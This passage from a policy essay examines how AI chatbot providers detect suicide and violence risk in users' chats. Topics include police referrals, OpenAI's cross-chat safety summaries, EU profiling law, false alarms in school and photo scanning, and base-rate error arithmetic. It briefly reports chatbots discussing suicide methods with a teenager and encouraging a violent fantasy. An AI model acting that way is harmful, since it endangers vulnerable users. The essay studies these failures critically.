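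Sending officers to someone who has only described suicidal thoughts is much harder to justify. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes critics' objection that armed police often lack training in calming a person in crisis and can make things worse. The article cites a man whom police killed in 2025 during a mental health crisis linked to chatbot use. His death proves the danger is real, but not how often visits end badly or how many save a life.

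A police visit can also lead to forced treatment. Holding someone in hospital may keep them alive through their worst hours, but it takes away their freedom and may discourage them from telling anyone next time. Suicide rates are high among people who have just left psychiatric hospitals, so a provider can't assume someone is safe once the police have taken them to a ward. These rates don't show that treatment caused the deaths, since hospitals admit people who are already at high risk.

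The case for timely contact also has gaps. In OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact, Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, said that psychological research consistently finds that social connection is protective. But people with close friends may be at lower risk for many reasons, so that finding doesn't prove that unexpectedly alerting one of those friends helps. OpenAI also tells users that, according to research, talking to a crisis counsellor significantly reduces distress and can stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts. This is more relevant, but people who call a crisis line have chosen to talk, unlike people who receive a welfare check they didn't ask for.

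The benefits of alerting a contact and of sending police are both uncertain, but a mistaken police visit does much more harm than a mistaken alert. This favours alerting a contact when people seem to be at risk, and calling emergency services when they report that they have already hurt themselves or are about to. Where there is a choice, a medical or mental health crew is better than armed officers.

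Even this narrow rule would be hard to apply. Al-Sibai asks how OpenAI would determine a user's precise location, and how it would stop people from posing as someone else in a chat to get police sent to that person's home.

Lawsuits also pressure companies to report doubtful cases involving suicide. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, told critics of OpenAI's police referrals that the referrals were a predictable result of "filing massive lawsuits" when unwell people came to harm. The Habib complaint fits his explanation, since it faults ChatGPT for not alerting emergency services. A ruling that focused on ChatGPT's answers would instead give OpenAI a reason to improve them.

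### Distress that never becomes explicit

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. As Peart and colleagues describe them, California requires developers to maintain a protocol for suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. Since November 2025, New York has required developers to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and to refer users to crisis services. As described, neither requirement involves telling the police or a relative.

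These demands are modest for a user like Adam, who expressed suicidal thoughts openly. He reportedly received more than 100 suggestions to seek help, which might have largely satisfied a duty to refer him, but a referral does little good if the assistant then discusses suicide methods.

Another problem, according to Peart and colleagues, is that both laws cover only expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm. Someone might mention sleeping badly while asking for a recipe, then later mention losing their appetite, and later still that they have stopped seeing friends. None of these remarks would trigger either law on its own, but together they should worry an attentive listener.

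To test how assistants handle this, the researchers worked with three mental health support workers in London. They wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each with five such remarks. In one version of a 21-message everyday conversation, the user made all five remarks in the last message. In another, the user made one every five messages. Two of the support workers decided what kind of reply each scenario called for, from gently suggesting support to setting the user's task aside to deal with the danger.

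The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. This is how often the replies met the support workers' standard:

| Model | Remarks together | Remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Spreading out the remarks weakened the models' replies but barely changed what the support workers expected, so the workers would see no reason for the weaker replies.

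The lowest figures look worse than they are. When the remarks were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions, memory and safety classifiers that providers add to their apps. They used another Claude model to grade the replies, which could have favoured the Claude models, which did best. However, one researcher's grades for a sample of 80 replies closely matched the grading model's.

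The results still show that a company could comply with a law that covers only explicit statements and miss many people in distress. Legislators could extend the duty to indirect signs, but the software would then have to combine small remarks into a judgement about the user. Within one conversation, it can do this without storing anything new, because the earlier messages are already there. If the remarks are weeks apart, the provider has to give the software access to old conversations or save a note about them, which is a risk profile.

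Every reply on the support workers' scale was addressed to the user, so an assistant could meet their standard by asking about the missed meals or suggesting a doctor, without the provider telling anyone else.

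## ChatGPT's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes safety summaries, which carry warning signs of suicide, self-harm and violence towards others from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. They are the clearest public case of chat logs feeding a profile, because they exist to change how ChatGPT answers a particular person.

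### How a note reaches a later chat

Suppose the warehouse worker who threatened to come back with his brother's rifle opens a new chat three days later and asks how to open a gun safe without the combination. Gun owners who have forgotten a code ask the same thing, so the question alone gives ChatGPT little reason for alarm.

With safety summaries, a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning could write a note recording that in the first chat the user threatened his foreman and mentioned a rifle. OpenAI keeps such notes for "a limited time". When the user asks about the safe, ChatGPT can use the note if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to calm the user in these situations, leave out dangerous details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how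 long ChatGPT should take it into account.

The notes are risk profiles, although OpenAI calls them factual and distinguishes them from the long-term memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers. Writing one requires judging which of a person's messages suggest that the person might hurt someone. ChatGPT may then respond differently to that person's question about a gun safe than it would if someone else asked.

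That is also the best argument for the notes. Without information from earlier chats, ChatGPT must either refuse every forgetful gun owner or help the warehouse worker. With a note, it can answer nearly everyone freely, and a person it wrongly suspects is refused an answer but keeps their liberty. But a note doesn't carry over to a new account if OpenAI fails to recognise whose it is, as with Jesse Van Rootselaar's second account.

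### Notes that users can't switch off

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how users can read a summary of what ChatGPT's ordinary memory contains, correct or delete entries, and turn the feature off. But Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, quotes a Futurism report on a study in which the chatbot had created 96% of the stored memories on its own, and 52% of them contained psychological insights about the user.

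Users cannot turn off safety summaries. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that turning off memory doesn't disable the safety features that use earlier context. These features also apply in temporary chats, even when the user has turned personalisation off, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Someone who opens a temporary chat to start fresh may still get answers influenced by an old safety summary.

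In its announcement and help pages, OpenAI leaves several things open:

- how long it keeps a note
- whether the user can see, correct or delete it
- whether deleting a chat also deletes the note about it
- whether human reviewers can read it
- whether the police can obtain it

Deleting a chat doesn't delete an ordinary saved memory that came from it, and might not delete a safety summary either. OpenAI removes the deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

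Reviewers who assess a flagged account already consider the user's behaviour over time, so they would be tempted to consult a ready-made summary of it. OpenAI's software writes the safety summaries by paraphrasing chat content, so it is unclear whether US police would need a warrant to obtain them, as they do for chats, or only a subpoena.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep some details secret. A person planning an attack who could read the note would learn what to leave out next time, and if they knew when it expired, they could wait until then. But telling users whether reviewers or the police can read the notes wouldn't help anyone evade detection.

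### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested its changes on conversations that imitated high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| | Within one long conversation | Across conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

Only the right-hand column bears on notes kept between chats. GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

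OpenAI did not publish the rates of safe responses before and after the changes. If 52% is a relative improvement, the rate could have risen from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to about 15%. OpenAI also appears to have tested the notes together with new training. If so, the figures don't show how much the notes helped on their own. Because the test conversations were designed to contain danger, a model that became warier of everyone with a note would also have scored well.

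OpenAI checked ordinary conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without safety summaries. But most people in ordinary conversations have never written anything that would prompt a summary. The summaries are more likely to harm people who have one but don't intend to hurt themselves or anyone else, such as a crime novelist, or a man who was suicidal in the spring and now wants to know how many painkillers he can take for a bad back. OpenAI did not report results for this group separately.

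The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI did not say whether people or software gave the scores, or what each point on the scale meant. A factuality average of 4.34 could mean few serious errors or many. If 66% of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, there may have been hardly any serious errors. If every note scored either 5 or 1, about one in six was badly wrong.

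### When a note is wrong

A false statement can be highly relevant. "The user has a rifle" might score 5 for relevance because it matters to a safety decision, even if the rifle belongs to his brother. A model could also attribute a sister's suicidal thoughts to the user who asked how to help her, or a narrator's murder plan to the novelist.

A note can match the chat perfectly and still be false. Darren Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought three guns, but his lawyer said he had never owned one. If OpenAI's evaluators checked the notes only against the conversations, they would have rated a note recording Zhou's claim as accurate even if the claim was false.

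The original conversation often contains evidence that would expose the mistake, such as a chapter heading above the murder scene, but a short note leaves most of that out. The user sees only an oddly cautious answer and doesn't know that a note caused it, so they have no reason to correct anything. If they get angry with ChatGPT, their anger may look like another warning sign.

As long as the notes affect only ChatGPT's answers, most mistakes will do little damage. The man with the bad back, for example, may have to ask a pharmacist instead. A mistake would matter far more if a reviewer treated it as fact when deciding whether to call the police, because officers might then arrive expecting an unarmed man to have a gun. Reviewers could avoid this by checking every note against the original messages, but only while OpenAI still has them. Deleting the chats early and keeping the notes would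 therefore protect users less than it seems to.

OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. These would be especially likely to produce mistaken notes about microbiologists and security researchers, whose work involves asking questions that would look suspicious.

### Ending chats and pausing accounts

On 30 October, OpenAI announced further measures, some of which depend on a user's history. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny. It will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens in multiple chats, OpenAI may pause the account. The company said the rollout would begin within a few weeks.

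OpenAI has not said what counts as a warning sign, and acknowledges that it is still working on how to recognise one reliably. It also hasn't said whether these measures use safety summaries. Even if they don't, OpenAI needs a record of the chats that ChatGPT ended to know when to pause an account.

Ending a chat makes sense when the assistant's answers are encouraging a fantasy, as ChatGPT's reportedly did in Tumbler Ridge, but less so when ChatGPT is calming a distressed user, who would then lose that support. A pause is easier to reverse than a ban, but the user can still go elsewhere.

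Another of the October measures needs no user profile. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, whatever the user's reason for asking. This denies historians and journalists some useful information, but nobody has to decide which of them is dangerous. For a narrow kind of information with few legitimate uses, a rule for everyone seems better than a note about the user. Such a rule would work badly for questions about gun safes and painkillers, which many people have good reason to ask.

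OpenAI will also withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even if they show no sign of violent intent. This still requires profiling, because OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour. An adult wrongly classed as a teenager can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, but OpenAI has announced no similar way for users to correct a mistaken safety summary.

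### Measuring the assistant's replies

A provider could instead monitor what its assistant writes. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that a company can't directly observe whether conversations are harming someone psychologically, because such harm depends on the person's circumstances and may emerge only over time. But it can observe its assistant's behaviour, which is also what it has the most power to change.

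The researchers, who work at Microsoft, built software to detect eight kinds of risky reply. In four, the assistant claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or human experiences. In the other four, it encourages the user's attachment to it, presents itself as a substitute for people, promises to agree with the user unconditionally, or helps the user violate someone's privacy.

The paper's best system uses a simple classifier to pick out suspicious replies, then has a language model check only those. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of its detections were correct on average, and it found 76% of the risky replies. It flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies from a study of conversations linked to delusions, compared with 1.5% in a sample of general chats. The risky replies also clustered. After one, the assistant's next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same behaviour,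 depending on the type of behaviour. A company could use such clusters to find conversations that are going wrong without assessing anyone's mental state.

The researchers trained the classifier on artificial conversations and have not shown that clusters of risky replies predict harm. They also warn that detections "should not be used to make judgments about specific users or conversations". Providers would have to restrain themselves, because a company that stored detections by account could easily work out which users were having the most troubling conversations. Akpinar and colleagues therefore recommend encrypting the results, restricting access and keeping them only as long as necessary.

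The approach suits many of the failures alleged in *Raine*, such as ChatGPT's advice to Adam about his mother. The eight categories don't cover discussion of suicide methods, but a company could add one that does. The software would then detect a fault in the product, and the company could fix it without profiling Adam.

Checking the assistant's replies would have been far less useful in Lee County. If Claude made no mistakes in responding to the woman's threats, software that looked only for bad replies would have found nothing. Checking replies can show a company how to improve its assistant, but it can't replace reading users' messages as a way to find people who are planning violence.

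### European rules on profiling

Users in Europe may be able to find out what a safety summary contains. Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health or behaviour. Safety summaries very probably meet this definition, even if they contain only facts, because a model selects the facts for their relevance to the user's risk. Notes on suicidal thoughts are probably also health data, which a company may process only under an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent.

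The GDPR allows a company to profile people if it has a legal basis for doing so. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites legitimate interests as the basis for much of the company's safety work, and protecting someone's vital interests in cases such as alerts about teenagers. The policy also lists users' rights to access, correct and delete their personal data, and to object to processing based on legitimate interests. A European user could ask OpenAI for any safety summary about them and demand that it correct an error. These rights have exceptions, and they are of little use to people who don't know the summaries exist.

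Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, it must let the person contest it and ask for human intervention. A cautious answer about a gun safe is unlikely to count as significant. An automatic pause might, if the user depends on ChatGPT for work. A police referral would be significant, but OpenAI can reply that trained staff review those cases.

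That reply would be weaker if the staff relied heavily on a safety summary. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender relied heavily on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a safety summary that largely determined a referral. The rules may also change, since the EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR on 21 May, the date of the Council of the EU's compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

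Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act looks stricter. It bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from their personality traits and characteristics. The law firm Freshfields points to the GDPR for the definition of profiling. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasises that the ban still allows some crime prediction. The ban also doesn't cover notes about suicide unless they are used to predict a crime. The Forum found that by early 2026 no regulator had announced any enforcement of the act's bans, which became enforceable in August 2025.

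The ban covers assessments based "solely" on personal characteristics. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, gives nationality, debt and type of car as examples from the European Commission's guidelines. To escape the ban, a company has to add something "real, substantial, and meaningful" to the assessment. A typed threat to shoot a foreman would probably qualify. A prediction of violence based on a note that a user is lonely, angry and fascinated by past massacres would be much closer to what the act forbids.

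The ban doesn't automatically cover private companies. DLA Piper (2025) explains that it applies to them particularly when they act on behalf of the police or predict crimes to comply with a law, such as rules against money laundering. OpenAI seems to do neither with its notes at present. If a European government required providers to identify dangerous users, the ban could apply to their predictions. The law would then have to make providers act on what users had threatened or planned, not on what kind of people they seemed to be.

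## False alarms in school monitoring and photo scanning

The harm from risk profiles depends heavily on how often they are wrong. AI companies largely don't disclose the error rates of their police referrals, according to work that Cheon and colleagues cite. Schools and photo storage services have scanned private material for longer, and some of their mistakes have become public through records requests, police files and lawsuits.

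### Pupils' accounts

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of ten months of Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. One pupil said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Staff also called members of a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their photos. Gaggle had already deleted the photos from their Google Drives, but some pupils had kept copies that showed it was a false alarm.

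Gaggle's accuracy depends on what counts as a correct alert. If it is anything that deserves an adult's attention, more than a third were correct, which is a good result and reflects how common unhappy teenagers are. Officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would be a few per cent of the alerts if all of them fell within the ten months. Many parents would accept 800 wasted alerts if the software saved even one pupil's life. But the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, points to the Associated Press's finding that no independent research supports the industry's claims to have saved thousands of lives.

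Some pupils also face more false alarms than others. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times, found that Gaggle alerts in Vancouver, Washington, involved about 10% of the district's pupils in a year, and about one in four at its arts school. One girl there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school in the district defended the alerts because they let her meet pupils she might not otherwise have met.

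A talk with a counsellor does an innocent pupil very little harm, but the consequences were far more serious for a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in 2023. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's" in a chat tied to her school email. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

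Flagging that sentence was an understandable mistake. The adults made a worse one when they treated it as a police matter instead of asking her friends what she meant. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended, and wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the school may have had little choice.

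Mental health alerts can have serious consequences too. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. The figure doesn't show how many of those children were in danger, because a hospitalisation doesn't prove that the alert was right. A civil rights lawyer told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

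The Lawrence figures are public only because a school district has to answer records requests. Nobody can use such a law to get the same figures from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even a school district may resist. The Lawrence district, which later replaced Gaggle with a similar program, tried to charge student journalists almost $13,000 for records about its monitoring. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the district had broken the state's open records law. The students' wider suit, which claims that the monitoring amounts to illegal searches, was still going on in July 2026.

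### A photograph for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photographs to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send some before a video appointment. His phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers. The New York Times reported the case in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), which calls the father only Mark.

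Google uses hash matching to find known abuse images, and since 2018 it has also used a classifier to look for new ones. The classifier flagged Mark's photos. Under Google's procedure, once a human moderator confirms a flag, the company locks the account, searches it for more material and reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Two days after taking the photos, Mark lost his email, his contacts and the pictures of his son's first years. Because he also had a Google phone plan, he lost his phone number and could no longer receive the security codes he needed for accounts at other companies.

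Within a week of the photos, San Francisco police had served warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and tried to tell Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark found out from a letter that arrived in December.

Mark then appealed to Google again, enclosing the police report. Google refused and, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*, permanently deleted his account. He considered suing but decided it "was probably not worth $7,000". A father in Houston had much the same experience that month. The police quickly cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either.

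Google stands by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't check the video, but thought it sounded like a family morning he would have wanted to record. Once reviewers suspected him, an innocent video may have looked like further evidence.

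The reporter saw the photographs and called the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit. They were innocent because the nurse had requested them, but a moderator could not see that from the images. A second moderator looking at the same image could easily have made the same mistake, whereas one question to Mark or his doctor would probably have settled it. Chat reviewers face a similar problem when a violent passage comes from a novel that the user is writing outside the chat.

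Mistakes like this can also be counted as successes in the statistics. In 2021 the national centre said it had alerted authorities to "over 4,260 potential new child victims", and the two fathers' sons were among them.

Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* claims an "incredibly low false positive rate". It attributes this to comparing uploads with confirmed abuse images, so the claim doesn't cover a classifier judging a new photo. Google suspended about 270,000 accounts in the six months the document describes. If only one suspension in a thousand was a mistake, Google wrongly suspended about 270 accounts.

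Even a correct match can point to an innocent person. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes a developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation but remained locked out of his accounts for months. Google now reviews an appeal in such cases at most twice. Reopening the case whenever police clear the user would have given both fathers a better chance.

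### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. Apart from the number of users, which is roughly ChatGPT's weekly total, the figures are invented.

Suppose 900 million people use an assistant in a week and one in a million of them is planning serious violence. Software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then uphold 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

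| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | About 900 million |
| Software flags | 810 | About 900,000 |
| Reviewers keep | 729 | About 9,000 |

Only 0.09% of the software's flags are correct. After review, about 9,700 cases remain and 7.5% of them are correct, so about 12 innocent people remain flagged for each planner identified. The process also misses 171 planners.

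You can get the same answer by multiplying odds. The software is 900 times as likely to flag a planner as anyone else (90% divided by 0.1%), and the reviewers are 90 times as likely to keep a flag on a planner as a flag on anyone else. Together they raise the odds that someone is a planner 81,000-fold, from about one in a million to about 0.08 to 1, which is a probability of about 7.5%.

This is what happens if one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

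| Change | Cases left after review | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,700 | 7.5% |
| Ten planners per million users | 16,300 | 45% |
| One planner per ten million users | 9,100 | 0.8% |
| Software catches every planner | 9,800 | 8.3% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.01% of others | 1,600 | 45% |
| Reviewers keep 10% of the false cases | 90,700 | 0.8% |

Making the software catch every planner barely changes the share that are right. Cutting its false alarms to a tenth raises that share from 7.5% to 45%. The last row is the most worrying because reviewers could plausibly be that much worse. The software has already removed the easy cases, so reviewers see the ones that look most like real threats.

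In the example, each user also has one chance a week to set off a false alarm. If the 0.1% rate applied to each message instead, someone who sent 100 messages would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent.

OpenAI reported just over 200 police referrals in a quarter, far fewer than the 9,700 cases in the example. Some stage of its process must therefore be much more selective, unless planners and false alarms are both far rarer than the example assumes. Stricter rules should make referrals more accurate, but they will probably also miss more planners.

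### Predicting suicide and violence

Published tests of suicide prediction are far more thorough than those of chat flags. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues, covered 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had good overall accuracy. But because suicide is rare, most were right 1% of the time or less when they predicted that a particular person would die by it.

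The share of correct predictions also depends on how common the predicted outcome is. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4% of mental health patients with risk scores in the top 5% attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide. The models ranked patients about equally well for both outcomes, but the percentages differ because attempts are much more common than deaths. The scores were still informative, since visits in the top 5% accounted for 48% of the suicide deaths.

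Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pooled results from 53 studies and found the algorithms no better than traditional questionnaires. It also assumed that a positive result raised the odds of harm tenfold, which is about the best the pooled results support. On that assumption, 0.1% of positive results among the general public would correctly predict a suicide within a year. Among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves, 66% would correctly predict more self-harm.

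The software in the worked example raises the odds 900-fold. That may be possible when someone types out a plan, but it would be very optimistic to expect it from a system that relied on a user's loneliness, anger or interest in past attacks.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. Of the 167 models they found, only 14 had been tested on outside data, but five of those performed well. They single out two of the five for also giving realistic probabilities. Seena Fazel, who co-wrote the review, helped build one of these two. The review rated every study that developed a model as being at high risk of bias.

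These reviews concern suicide and self-harm. For violence, *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) cites OxMIV, a tool that researchers tested on people in England with a first episode of psychosis. Because that group is small and already known to mental health services, a good result there would not show that a provider could pick out dangerous people among hundreds of millions of strangers.

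### Fiction, jokes and venting

A modern language model can take a whole conversation into account, so it should misread jokes and stories less often than software that looks for alarming words. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model on real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work.

Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The language model had flagged all six, plus five others, so 6 of its 11 flags were right. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of the conversations without such content. This is a strong result, but it comes from a sample in which 1% of conversations had such content. At the same rate of false flags, the model would wrongly flag about 7.6 million of the 900 million users in the worked example.

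The threshold for flagging a conversation made a large difference to the share of false alarms. The researchers ran the model four times on each conversation. For September 2025, they required only one flag in four runs, and clinicians checked the flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of 276 (84%). For December, the researchers required three flags, and the clinicians found nothing in 33 of 68 (49%). The looser rule had added 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, and Ash did not fail to offer crisis help when it was needed in any of them. Running a model several times and acting only when most runs flag the conversation looks like an easy way to avoid many false alarms.

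Role-play causes more false alarms. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 conversations that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had posted on Reddit. One Mistral model wrongly flagged 90% of the 465 harmless conversations, while GPT-5.4 flagged 26%, Claude Opus 4.6 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 9%. In one horror story, a man drags the user's character away, and some models classed the scene as physical aggression.

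These rates come from a hard test, and would be alarming in ordinary use. The researchers had kept only conversations that at least four of six smaller models had called unsafe, so the harmless ones were unusually hard to classify. The tested models also had to judge whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, not whether the user was dangerous. A model with a low false alarm rate can still be inaccurate. The lowest rate, 3%, came from a small Qwen model that classified only about half of all the conversations correctly.

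*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can tell what users mean. It compared a language model's labels for real chats with people's judgements. People agreed with the model on eight of ten messages it labelled as expressing a user's violent thoughts, and on eight of ten for suicidal thoughts. They agreed on only three of ten replies it labelled as validating a user's violent feelings, a category that excluded fiction and role-play. Ten messages are too few for a precise estimate, and the model had flagged half of the messages in each sample, unlike the mix a provider scans.

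In all three studies, people set the correct answers by reading the same text the model was given. This can show whether a model recognises a violent thought, but not whether the person who typed it was going to act on it. Testing that would require researchers to track what users later did, including users nobody reported.

### Dialect and language

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The people labelling the training data called fewer of those tweets offensive when researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity classifier gave African American English an average toxicity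 score 1.8 times that of standard American English.

Newer language models can have the same problem in a less visible form. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes work by Hofmann and colleagues in which GPT-4 and similar models were positive about African Americans when a prompt stated their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. A company that tested for bias by stating each user's race could miss this.

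In the worked example, doubling the software's false flags for one group would double the number of innocent people in that group who reached human review. The share of that group's cases that were correct after review would fall from 7.5% to 3.9%. Reviewers who didn't know the dialect might widen the gap further.

Speakers of other languages may get less protection as well. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety software, tested five open systems in 11 languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than native speakers at telling them apart. One of the stronger systems, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, had these error rates:

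| Language | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% |

The system had its lowest false alarm rate in Hindi, but it could hardly tell hateful Hindi statements from harmless ones, so that rate alone is a misleading measure of how well it treated Hindi speakers. Larger models did much better than a small one in nine of the languages but barely better in Arabic or Hindi, which widened the gap between languages. These models were built to judge requests to an AI, not hate speech, and the harmless statements were deliberately difficult, so the exact rates won't carry over to threats in ordinary chats.

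*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that several models marked all or nearly all of the calls in one test as "at risk". They missed almost no at-risk calls, but only about half of their flags were right, because about half of the calls were at risk. When a model flags every call, its flags don't help the helpline tell which callers are at risk. Translating the calls into English could preserve accuracy and may be one remedy, though the researchers say it needs testing on other data.

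### When a low hit rate is good enough

Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a prediction tool shouldn't be dismissed just because most of its flags are wrong, since the right threshold depends on what happens to the person flagged. They cite a study by Ross and colleagues of suicide prediction in American primary care, which calculated how accurate a model would have to be to justify its cost. For safety planning and telephone calls, at least 0.07% of flagged patients, or about 1 in 1,400, would have to be people who would otherwise die by suicide. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figure was 0.2%.

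This argument is strong when a flag leads to help. An unneeded call from a clinic does little harm, and some patients who would have survived without it may still welcome it.

The same argument can even support some police visits. A response does more good than harm if the benefit of one correct case outweighs the harm of all the mistaken ones that come with it. In the worked example, there are about 12 mistaken cases for each correct one after review. Most people would probably accept 12 brief, polite visits to stop a massacre, but a visit doesn't always stop one. If it worked one time in ten, there would be over 120 mistaken visits for each attack prevented. That might still be worth it if each mistake meant a knock on the door, but it would be very hard to defend if each meant a strip search and a night in a cell, or a warrant for everything in someone's account.

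A provider also can't be sure that the response to a flag will stay mild. Gaggle's chief executive wanted schools to use alerts for early help, but a school in Tennessee passed one to the police. Flags that are only accurate enough to justify offering a helpline number should therefore expire quickly and stay out of any file that reviewers or police might later use as evidence that someone is dangerous.

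## Whether people hold back when they know they are watched

Risk profiling harms people it flags by mistake, but it would also harm people it never flags if knowing they were watched kept them from seeking information or help they are entitled to. The best-known evidence on this chilling effect comes from Wikipedia, search engines and clinics, and researchers have only begun to study it in AI assistants.

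### Three effects that look alike

Suppose OpenAI announced that it had referred 1,000 users to the police, and messages about killing fell by a tenth the following week. Very different people could have caused that fall:

- Someone planning an attack might switch to another service, or run an open model on their own computer, where no company can read the chats. The provider would lose its chance to detect them.
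- Someone who wants help with suicidal or violent thoughts might stop mentioning them. Justice Clark predicted this in his *Tarasoff* dissent.
- Someone with no dangerous thoughts might avoid a lawful subject. A novelist might drop a poisoning scene, or a nurse might not ask how much of a drug is fatal.

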